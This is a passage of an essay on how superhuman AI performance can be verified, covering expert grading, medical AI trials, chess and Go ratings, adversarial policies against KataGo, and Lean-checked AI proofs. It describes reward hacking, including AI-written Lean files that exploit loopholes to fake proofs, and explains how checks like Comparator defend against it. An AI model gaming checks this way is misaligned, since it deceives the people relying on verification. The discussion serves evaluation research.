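# Which AI abilities can be checked by results, and which only by expert judgment

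## What it takes to check a performance better than any human's

Some tests of AI systems are scored by results, such as whether the system wins a game or whether a proof-checking program accepts its proof. Experts grade other work, such as a strategy paper or a plan for a laboratory's next year of research, because its results come late or are hard to separate from the effects of other events. Expert grading worked tolerably well as long as the experts were better at the task than the system. It may not do so when the system is better than they are, because a weaker judge can mistake an improvement for an error.

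Discussions of AI risk often include the claim that a system's abilities are easier to verify than its motives. The claim depends on someone being able to judge the results. A system that behaves well in a test may have good motives or may only be trying to pass, and its behaviour looks the same either way. Factoring is easier to verify, because a system that cannot factor a large number cannot fake the factors. But suppose a system advises a central bank to do the opposite of what all the bank's economists recommend, and the economy then does well. Nobody can be sure whether the advice was brilliant or lucky, because nobody can observe how the economy would have done under the economists' policy.

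Ground truth is the fact against which a tester scores an answer, such as whether a patient has a tumour, and it does not depend on any judge's opinion. An outcome check scores an answer by what happens, such as a won game or an accepted proof. Expert judgment is scoring by the opinion of qualified people, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Superhuman means better at a task than the best humans, not just the average person. A claim of superhuman performance therefore depends on a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same task under stated conditions. A system can beat a baseline set by ordinary annotators and still do worse than the best specialists.

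### Properties of a good check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify, and uses them to support a prediction about which tasks AI will master. The first five rows of the table below show these properties. Wei was writing about training AI systems, where a computer may need to score millions of attempts. Checking whether a system has surpassed the best humans can be slower, but the task must also have three more properties, shown in the last rows.

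| Property | What it requires | A case that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees on what a good answer is | The style of an essay |
| Speed | Checking one answer takes seconds | Tracing every factual statement in a long essay |
| Scale | A tester can check many answers at once | Review by a small panel of specialists |
| Low noise | The score follows the quality of the answer closely | A single hand of poker |
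| Graded reward | The score ranks good answers above adequate ones | A pass/fail examination |
| Short delay | The result exists soon after the answer | A new diet |
| No dependence on a counterfactual outcome | What did happen is enough to fix the score | A central bank's decision on interest rates |
| Small specification gap | Passing the check and doing what people want nearly coincide | Software whose tests overlook a security hole |

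A check that is quick to perform may still involve a long delay. Reading in a hospital record whether a patient developed cancer takes a minute, but the record may not exist until three years later. Noise is the mildest of these defects because repetition averages it out. A good poker player loses many hands and still comes out ahead over thousands. Repetition helps much less with a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened had a different choice been made. A tester who can randomly assign many similar cases to one choice or the other can use each group to estimate what would have happened to the other, but nobody can do that with a war or a monetary union.

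The specification gap is the difference between what a check tests and what people want. It tends to do more harm as systems improve, because a capable system has more ways to find answers that satisfy only the check. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test.

Wei's example of a task with all five of his properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests candidate solutions, works on problems of this sort. The puzzle also does well on the three added properties, and it is especially useful for checking superhuman work because a checker can confirm that a new packing is smaller than the record without knowing the best one. By contrast, scores on an exam with an answer key can't exceed 100%, and the exam's author had to know the answers.

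### When checking is easier than doing

A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Wei gives the example of a large website, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though a layperson can quickly see whether it works. Preparation can make checking easier still. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases lets people check code without reading it line by line. For other tasks, checking takes as much work as producing the answer, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

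A Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find, and most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are likewise much slower to solve than to check. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, so this belief offers no assurance about tasks in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. Writing a computer program that eventually halts is trivial, yet no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts. A customer doesn't have to accept every possible program, however, and can send back an obscure one and ask for a version that obviously halts or comes with a proof that it does. This works wherever the supplier can put the work into a form the customer can follow. Mathematics has such a form, but it is hard to say what one would look like for a foreign policy.

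Alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano have long disagreed about how easy it is to verify solutions. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth attributes to Christiano the view that it is generally easy, and rejects it. He argues that any keyboard or refrigerator, researched in depth, will usually turn out to have flaws that make the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. In a harder case from the discussion under the post, a hundred workers build a product that works only if every part does. It fails at launch, and the worker who made one connector cannot tell even afterwards whether that connector was at fault.

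Commenters answered that this sets the bar too high. A buyer with an hour to spare does not need the best possible refrigerator, only a better one than they could build in that hour, and civilization depends on this kind of delegation. The commenters seem right about delegation. But measuring a superhuman system requires checking to be easy enough for humans, not just easier than doing the task. By definition, no human can do the task at that level, so checking could be far easier than doing it and still be too hard for any human.

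People can confirm a reported security hole in a program by breaking in, but no comparable demonstration can show that the program has no holes, because that claim covers every possible attack.

### A diagnosis scored two ways

Suppose experts label a large set of scans yes or no for a disease, and 90% of their labels are right. Three AI systems then read the same scans, and a tester who has no other way to know the right answers scores each system by how often it agrees with the experts.

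| System | Agreement with the experts | Correct about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 90% | 100% |
| Right 95% of the time, errors independent of the experts' | 86% | 95% |
| Copies the experts, mistakes included | 100% | 90% |

The perfect system loses a point wherever the experts erred. The second system agrees with the experts when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%), since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so it scores 86%. The system that is no better than the experts therefore ranks first, and the second system ranks last even though it is clearly better than the experts.

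If a system's errors were always independent of the experts' errors, a tester could correct for the experts' mistakes with simple algebra. Without that assumption, the tester can learn little from the score. When the experts are right 90% of the time, a system that agrees with them 90% of the time might never be wrong, or it might be right only 80% of the time, repeating every expert mistake and adding as many of its own. This problem is easy to overlook while systems are weak. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimated from a sample of 197 clips that its labels were 97.1% accurate, and warned that a score much above this would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. Its best model scored 86.13%, still well below that level.

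A system trained on expert labels can become more accurate than the experts who supplied them. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality tests, and fitted a simple formula to predict each clinician's diagnoses. The formulas were almost always more accurate at diagnosing patients than the clinicians they were based on. People judge the same case differently on different days, and a formula removes that inconsistency but keeps the clinician's systematic tendencies, including errors.

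Testers can get more out of imperfect labels by pooling them. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) worked out when this is enough to show that a system beats the humans who made the labels. Two experts agree at least as often as both are right, so if one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, the average expert's accuracy cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement between experts. Under a further assumption, the system's true accuracy is at least its agreement with the pooled label. If that agreement is higher than the upper limit on the experts' accuracy, the system is more accurate than the average expert.

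The method works on the example. When five independent experts are each right 90% of the time, any two of them agree 82% of the time, which puts the limit on their average accuracy at 92.5% (the formula also counts each expert's perfect agreement with himself). Their majority vote is right about 99% of the time. The system that is right 95% of the time agrees with that vote on about 94% of scans, which is above the limit, so it passes, although a single expert's labels had ranked it last. The method's weak point is its further assumption that, on scans where the pooled label is wrong, the system is right more often than it makes the same mistake. The copying system violates this assumption and still earns a perfect score. Experts with the same training may also share blind spots, which a majority vote would repeat. Even when the assumption holds, passing shows only that a system is better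 than the average annotator, which is a lower bar than superhuman performance.

A different difficulty is that disagreement among experts can make a model appear to outperform them. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three radiologists with several AI models on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. It modelled a further expert's answer as the flip of a biased coin. Where three of the five gave the majority answer, another radiologist should match it about 60% of the time, hardly better than a guess. The measured figure was 63%, against 95% on images where the five agreed. For spotting medical devices in the image, the radiologists' score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.98 on unanimous images to 0.72 on split ones. The models stayed near 0.76 on both, so they outscored the radiologists on the split images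 only because the radiologists' score fell.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how much the experts agreed. This exposes weak systems but does little to identify superhuman ones. Human readers already score near the top of the scale on images where the experts were unanimous, and the majority label can hardly be treated as fact when the experts were split.

Experts can help measure a system's accuracy even when none of them knows the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists who can only rule out an option in their own field. Suppose a question has five options and a specialist correctly rules out one of the four wrong ones, picked at random. A system that is wrong 20% of the time will choose the excluded option 5% of the time, so a tester can multiply that 5% by four to estimate the error rate without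 learning the right answers. The specialists still have to be right about what they exclude.

Checking what later happened to the patients restores the true order in the table. A team at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, did this for REDMOD, an AI model that searches routine CT scans for early signs of pancreatic cancer. Doctors had originally read all the scans as normal, Mayo Clinic reports, so scoring the model by those readings would have counted every cancer it caught as an error. The team instead used 219 scans from patients who were later diagnosed with cancer and 1,243 from people who remained free of cancer for at least three years. On the data held back for testing, the model found 73.0% of the cancers and radiologists found 38.9%, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*. For scans taken more than two years before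 diagnosis, the figures were 68% and 23%.

Detection rates alone do not show who reads scans better, because a reader who raises more alarms also finds more cancers. The model raised false alarms on about 19 in every 100 healthy scans. Cancers were also far more common in this collection than among ordinary patients. BMJ Group (2026) quotes the researchers as calling a trial on new patients "paramount".

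Outcomes can also show that an apparently superhuman result is not one. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 breast cancers that doctors had diagnosed within two years of a normal screening. When radiologists reviewed the screening images, they found grounds for further tests in 37 cases and none in the other 82. A commercial AI system gave 13.4% of those 82 a suspicion score of 50 or more out of 100, but it scored the same share of a reference group of women without breast cancer that high. At that threshold, its alarms on the 82 are therefore what chance would produce, and do not show that it can detect cancers radiologists cannot see. It did better on the 37 cases where radiologists had also found something on review, giving half of them such a score.

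An AI's warnings are easier to check on archived scans because no one acted on them. When doctors do act, nobody knows how a treated patient would have fared without treatment, but random assignment makes it possible to compare groups. In the Swedish MASAI trial, summarized in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Finding more cancers doesn't by itself show a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The better measure is how many cancers surface between screenings. The AI-supported group had 12% fewer of these, but the difference could be due to chance.

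### When experts deserve trust

When no such outcome is available, everything depends on the judges. Daniel Kahneman, known for showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein, known for showing how well it serves firefighters and nurses, set out to map their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test did. People who forecast individual share prices or distant political events meet neither. Poker is regular enough despite its element of chance, because better play reliably improves the odds.

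The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if it returns accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes his examples of the meteorologist, who soon learns whether it rained, and the emergency-room physician, who often never learns what happened to the patient. Feedback can also be plentiful but false. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and did not wash his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients, and this kind of error can mislead outcome checks as well as experts.

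An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accurate judgment. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and remained sure of his verdicts even after the training school's statistics had shown them to be nearly worthless. Professionals can also be skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Auditors, for example, may be expert on accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud, and outsiders can't easily tell which tasks they do well. Rater agreement, or how often two qualified judges reach the same verdict on the same work, gives some warning of unreliable judgment. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), ratings of AI-written research plans varied more between experts than between the systems being compared. But high agreement is weaker evidence that judgments are reliable than low agreement is that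 they are unreliable, because judges can share a mistake.

Experts cannot easily fill in where outcomes are missing, because they become trustworthy through outcomes. Where results are late and ambiguous for the tester, they were usually late and ambiguous for the expert who was learning to judge them. Expert judgment is most reliable as a shortcut, when the result will exist eventually and the judge has seen many like it. Even then, the judge has practiced only on human work. Chess offers some evidence that experts can recognize work better than their own. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker grandmasters could not find the best moves of Fischer or Kasparov but could see that they were right when someone led them through the idea. It is much less clear whether the same holds for a policy paper that no human could have written, because a persuasive explanation can be wrong, and outside chess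 there may be no result to check it against.

### What a success proves and a failure does not

A system has an ability if it performs the task under some conditions, so one genuine success establishes the ability. A single failure doesn't establish that the system lacks it, because that would mean failing under all reasonable conditions. The system may have had poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or it may have held back if its training gave it a reason to. The same asymmetry explains part of the appeal of the claim about abilities and motives, since one example can show that a system can do something, while a claim that it would never do something covers every situation it will ever meet.

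A system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to check. It may simply be lucky. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that someone guessing at random on yes/no questions has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, and almost no chance of getting eighty out of a hundred. The system may also have seen the answer in its training data, or found a way to satisfy the check without doing the task. And often the test is a proxy test, which measures something easier to measure that people take as a sign of the ability, so a pass proves only the easier thing.

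Testers can reasonably conclude that a system lacks an ability if its score stops rising even as they vary the instructions, supply better tools, allow many attempts and train it on similar tasks. But this conclusion also depends on their efforts to draw the ability out, so a later team with a better method can overturn it without changing the system.

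## Chess and Go, where results measure skill

A beginner who knows the rules of chess can confirm a checkmate between two grandmasters without understanding the moves that led to it. Games end within hours, programs can play thousands of them overnight, and the players want to win, so there is almost no specification gap. Results should therefore measure superhuman skill in chess and Go if they can measure it in any field.

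### What a rating gap predicts

Chess organizations rate players by a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how a game between them will go. If a player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), about 91%, and a gap of 1,200 gives 1/(1 + 0.001), about 99.9%. After a game the rating moves in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score, so a player who keeps beating the prediction rises until it fits.

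The table shows how the results of a 100-game match change as the gap grows, assuming the stronger side wins or draws every game.

| Rating gap | Expected score | Draws | Chance of winning all 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | about 1 game in 5 | practically none |
| 800 | 99% | about 1 in 50 | 14% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | about 1 in 500 | 82% |
| 1,600 | 99.99% | about 1 in 5,000 | 98% |

In a match against the human champion, a program rated 1,200 points higher would usually win every game, and so would one rated 1,600 points higher. A tester who saw only those results could not tell which program was stronger.

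Large gaps cause problems in human ratings too. FIDE, the international chess federation, used to treat any gap above 400 points as if it were 400, so the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura could gain 0.8 points by beating any opponent, however weak. FIDE changed the rule in 2025. Nakamura then won a small Canadian tournament with 5.5 points out of 6 but lost 3.4 rating points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025).

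When one player is much stronger than the other, a handicap can make the results of a match informative again. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, estimated that version 11 would be about as strong as the human champion if the program had a thousandth of the champion's thinking time.

### Engines rated against each other

Testers now mostly match chess programs, or engines, against other engines of similar strength rather than against humans. The ratings also allow comparisons between engines that have never met. If engine A takes ten points for every one that B takes from it, and B does the same to C, the formula predicts that A would outscore C by a hundred to one. Stockfish's developers put version 17 up to 46 rating points above version 16, version 18 up to 46 above version 17, and version 19, released in September 2026, up to 44 above version 18. These gains total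 at most 136 points, enough for version 19 to score about 69% against version 16. No human could have detected any of them by playing the programs.

The chain is weak at the human end. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) still ranked Magnus Carlsen first among humans in November 2026, and ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026) gave another leading player, Fabiano Caruana, an Elo of 2784. For engines, Banks (2026) published several lists from a group of volunteer testers in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. The same engine, Stockfish 18, was rated 4093 on the list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and 3829 on a list for another set of shuffled positions. Only rating differences within a list are meaningful, because the formula uses only those differences, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction.

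Subtracting Caruana's 2784 from 4093 therefore doesn't measure how far the engine is ahead of him. More games between engines would not fix this, and CCRL (2026) had already counted 808,907 of them on its Fischer random list by February. The chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman pointed out in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that two well-known engine lists roughly agree near 3500 but differ by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines as strong as good amateurs. Anyone linking the engine scale to the human one would have to do it in that range. The disagreement leaves the size of the lead uncertain, although Stockfish 18 is stronger than any human even on old hardware.

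### When experts grade the moves

Testers could also have measured chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the researcher David Manheim imagines someone choosing a method in 1970. Mac Hack VI, a program of that period, could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. A panel of grandmasters would have ranked it and its successors about right for decades. By the late 1990s, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, grandmasters no longer always preferred the winning moves, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless.

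The panel might not have noticed that the programs were still improving. Its members could have gone on agreeing with each other while the grades they gave levelled off, just as they would if the programs had stopped improving. Manheim notes that even a grandmaster who played the machines could not necessarily have told whether they were slightly better or far better. Games between engines settled that question, and showed that programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to become far better than the best humans.

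Experts misjudged a move in the March 2016 Go match between AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever played so early. One of the English-language commentators, a professional of the highest rank, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. According to AlphaGo's model of human play, a human had about one chance in 10,000 of choosing it. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

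A test that scored programs by their agreement with expert moves would have marked move 37 as an error, which is a clear example of the general problem with expert labels. The win does not quite prove that the move was good, because a result scores a whole game and AlphaGo might have won in spite of move 37. To judge the move alone, a tester can set up the position again, let strong programs play it out many times with that move and with the usual alternative, and compare the scores. Outside board games, a tester can rarely observe what would have happened after a different choice.

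Chess players now grade moves again, using engines as judges, and they trust the engines because of the engines' results. Ranking players by their moves can still give a different order from ranking them by their results. ChessDS ranks humans by analyzing each move they play. On its list of 8 November 2026, Caruana was ninth, although he had a higher Elo than all eight players above him. Nodirbek Yakubboev was third with an Elo of 2712.

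Most fields have no contest that could replace the graders, which worries Manheim. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, but they keep to the speed limit, so nobody finds out whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. A carmaker could at least test this on a track. His medical example is more troubling, because if a program prescribes a drug that doctors believe will harm the patient, they will refuse to give it, and the recovery that would have proved the program right never happens.

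Some public leaderboards give chatbots Elo-style ratings based on which of two answers users prefer. These look like chess ratings, but each "win" is a user's opinion rather than the result of a game, so users' mistakes in judging the answers affect the ratings.

### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

Elo ratings rank all players on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C easily. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, built programs that break this rule. Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They trained an opponent, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could query KataGo's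 network during training but could not see the network's weights.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this with a rule about passing, they developed a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

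This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used ten million steps a move, which takes more than an hour on high-end home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

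KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by adding ring positions to a small part of the program's training games. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the patched program at 4,096 search steps a move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. The table gives the win rates of newly trained adversaries against each defended program at 65,536 search steps a move.

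| Defence | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (KataGo's network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

Each round of training taught the program to resist the attack it had practised on. After the nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier adversaries most of the time. But it still lost to variations that looked trivial to humans, who find one ring about as easy to handle as another. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 network at 512 steps, but worked less well against deeper search.

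Some of this evidence favours the defenders. One new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 steps but in only 4% at 4,096, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this sort might mean that exploiting KataGo would take too much computing to be practical. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so these results do not show how today's versions would do.

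KataGo was superhuman against people who played Go in the ordinary way, but it lost to an otherwise weak program trained to beat it. Its rating averages over the opponents it has played, so it doesn't measure the worst case. Game theorists measure that by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against a player than against perfect play. Researchers can compute exploitability exactly for some small games. For Go they can only search for attacks, and when a search finds none, a better search still might.

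Something similar happened in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, programs beat top humans at both games, but humans learned to beat the programs as they gained experience against them. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side starts with an advantage, there is a strategy that won't lose on average to any opponent. Brown and Sandholm suggest that the video-game programs were beatable because their training didn't guarantee finding such a strategy.

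### Taking the luck out of poker

Poker professionals cannot play a million hands against a program to even out the luck. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 12 days, against five professionals at a time from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at the game. Pluribus finished with a loss, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation in the AIVAT* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026). Brown and Sandholm still concluded that it was the stronger player, based on a score corrected for luck.

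The correction, which *AIVAT* (2016) introduced, starts from a rough estimate of what each situation is worth to the program. Each time the dealer turns a card, or the program picks at random among its options, the testers know the probability of everything that could have happened. They can therefore compute

adjusted result = actual result − estimated value of what happened + average estimated value of what could have happened

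Suppose the estimate values a pair of aces at $500 and the average deal at $0. If Pluribus gets the aces, the testers subtract $500 from its result, so a $600 win counts as a $100 win and a $300 win counts as a $200 loss. These corrections average out to zero even if the estimates are poor, so the method favours nobody. Good estimates make the adjusted results less scattered. Pluribus also computes how it would have played every other hand it might have held, and the testers average over those hands as well.

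This cut the variance about ninefold, so the 10,000 hands gave as much precision as about 90,000 uncorrected ones, which would have taken 108 days to play at the same pace. After the correction, Pluribus was ahead by 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a very high rate among professionals. The big blind is a forced bet, here $100, so the lead was $4.80 a hand. The standard error was 25 thousandths of a big blind. Without the correction it would have been roughly 75, too large to distinguish a lead of 48 from luck.

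Even the corrected figure isn't overwhelming evidence, since a program with no edge would do as well about 3% of the time. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm report that the program won by 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that Pluribus had an edge. They provide little evidence about individual humans, because people do not choose their moves with known probabilities and the testers could not correct for those choices. Outside games, in business strategy for instance, nobody knows the odds of the other events either.

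The correction is valid only if the testers fix their estimates before they see the hands. Kim and Sandholm showed this by tuning the estimates on the published Pluribus data. With one tuning, all 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because players can only win what others at the table lose. With other tunings, they could make the same player appear to be a certain winner or a certain loser. They add that the 2019 results were correct.

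## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A proof involves no luck and no opponent, so a tester does not need thousands of repetitions to know it is right. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased AI model. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement about which computing problems are hard, and OpenAI published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood hardly any of the new proofs. People already had good reason to believe the Unique Games proof, because Lean had accepted it.

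### What the conjecture says

Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns puzzles called unique games. The player gives each variable one of k values. Each constraint links two variables, and for any value of one, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. Suppose x, y and z can each be 0, 1 or 2, and counting starts again at 0 after 2. The constraints y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 1 can all hold, as when x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2. If the last constraint is x = z + 2 instead, the three together imply x = x + 1, which is impossible, so at most two can hold.

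A computer can quickly tell whether all the constraints of a game can hold together, by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. This method fails when even the best solution breaks a few constraints, because following a broken constraint makes every value derived from it unreliable. Khot conjectured that, if k is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from one in which at most 1% can, and that the same is true for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. NP-hard means that a fast method for this task would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

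*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) states the theorem in terms of a fast procedure that turns any 3SAT formula into a unique game. A 3SAT formula is a list of logical conditions, and the problem is to decide whether all of them can be true at once. For any ε and δ between 0 and ½, if the conditions can all be true, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the game's constraints can hold together, and if they can't, at most a fraction δ can. A fast way to tell these two kinds of game apart would therefore give a fast way to solve 3SAT, and with it every problem in NP.

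Max-Cut is the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The theorem implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

An open problem comes with a human baseline, since nobody has solved it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own after rumours of an AI proof spread in September. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced results for 372 of the about 4,000 problems it tried, or 9%, with an average of about three hours of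 computing per result.

### From a statement to a verdict

To check a theorem in Lean, someone first writes the statement in its formal language. For the Unique Games Conjecture, this means defining a game, the share of its constraints that can hold, and what counts as a fast procedure. Mathlib, a shared library, supplies definitions of common objects such as the real numbers.

The author, human or AI, then writes the proof in the same language. Authors mostly use commands such as "simplify this expression", and Lean expands each command into steps that use only basic rules. For example, a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 uses the two rules that define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Since 2 is 1 + 1, the second rule turns 2 + 2 into (2 + 1) + 1. It also turns 2 + 1 into (2 + 0) + 1, and the first rule replaces 2 + 0 with 2. The result is 2 with 1 added twice, which is how Lean defines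 4. A research proof works the same way but can be hundreds of thousands of lines long.

Finally, a small program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows the rules. The check doesn't depend on why the author took a step or where the argument is going, so the kernel can check a proof that no human could have found.

A panel of experts might well have rejected the Unique Games paper. Moshkovitz found it so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without AI help, and compared it to the work of someone on psychedelics. Mihalis Dafermos, a Princeton expert on black holes, looked at several other papers from the release and told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that he could not point to a specific flaw, but that they were too vague to count as proofs. Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean version by 10 October, so mathematicians had to rely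 on reading for the rest. By that date, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a misplaced minus sign, and 14 other proofs had needed repairs.

More of that reading may soon be unnecessary. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, recounts that the mathematician Peter Scholze asked in December 2020 for a formal check of a proof he wasn't sure of, and that a large team took until July 2022 to finish it. Scott Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes using AI to translate a 145-page paper of his into 270,000 lines of Lean in about 36 hours. A well-known theorem on the flow of fluids took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines.

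### What people still have to read

Every proof assumes some statements, called axioms. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets an author merge objects that count as equivalent, and the third, the axiom of choice, lets an author pick an element from any nonempty collection. An author could cheat by adding the conjecture itself as an axiom, but Lean prints a list of the axioms behind any theorem, so this is easy to spot.

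A dishonest Lean file could also make one statement look like another, because it can run code and change notation while Lean is processing it. Training that rewards an AI for accepted proofs also rewards it for finding such loopholes, which would be reward hacking. A tool called Comparator guards against these loopholes. The tester puts the statement in one file with the proof left blank, takes the AI's proof from another file, and lists the permitted axioms, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*. If the check succeeds, the kernel has accepted the AI's proof of exactly the tester's statement, using only the permitted axioms. Users still have to trust the computer, the software that isolates the AI's file, and the kernel. If they also run a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct, according to Reservoir, Lean's package directory.

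Someone must still read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. Reservoir's *2-Coloring Cycles in One Round* directs readers to fewer than 200 lines of a project with more than 17,000. For ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The October release also includes a result on the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, while the formal statement takes nine lines. Leech and colleagues think the statement would be hard to rig because it uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

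Even a short definition can contain a serious mistake. If the formal version of the Unique Games Conjecture omitted the requirement that the procedure be fast, the theorem would be trivial. A slow procedure could try every way of satisfying the 3SAT formula, then output one of two fixed games. If the formula is satisfiable, it would output a game whose constraints can all hold at once. Otherwise, it would output a game with two variables, which take values from 0 to 99, and a hundred constraints, y = x, y = x + 1 and so on up to y = x + 99. Only one of these can hold at a time. The kernel would accept this proof, even though it would show nothing about hard problems.

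### A correct proof of the wrong statement

In 1948 Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions of the form 1/a, with a a positive whole number. For n = 5, for example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. In Lean the conjecture looks like this:

```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 2) :
  ∃ a b c : ℕ, a > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ c > 0 ∧
    (4 : ℚ) / n = 1 / a + 1 / b + 1 / c
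```

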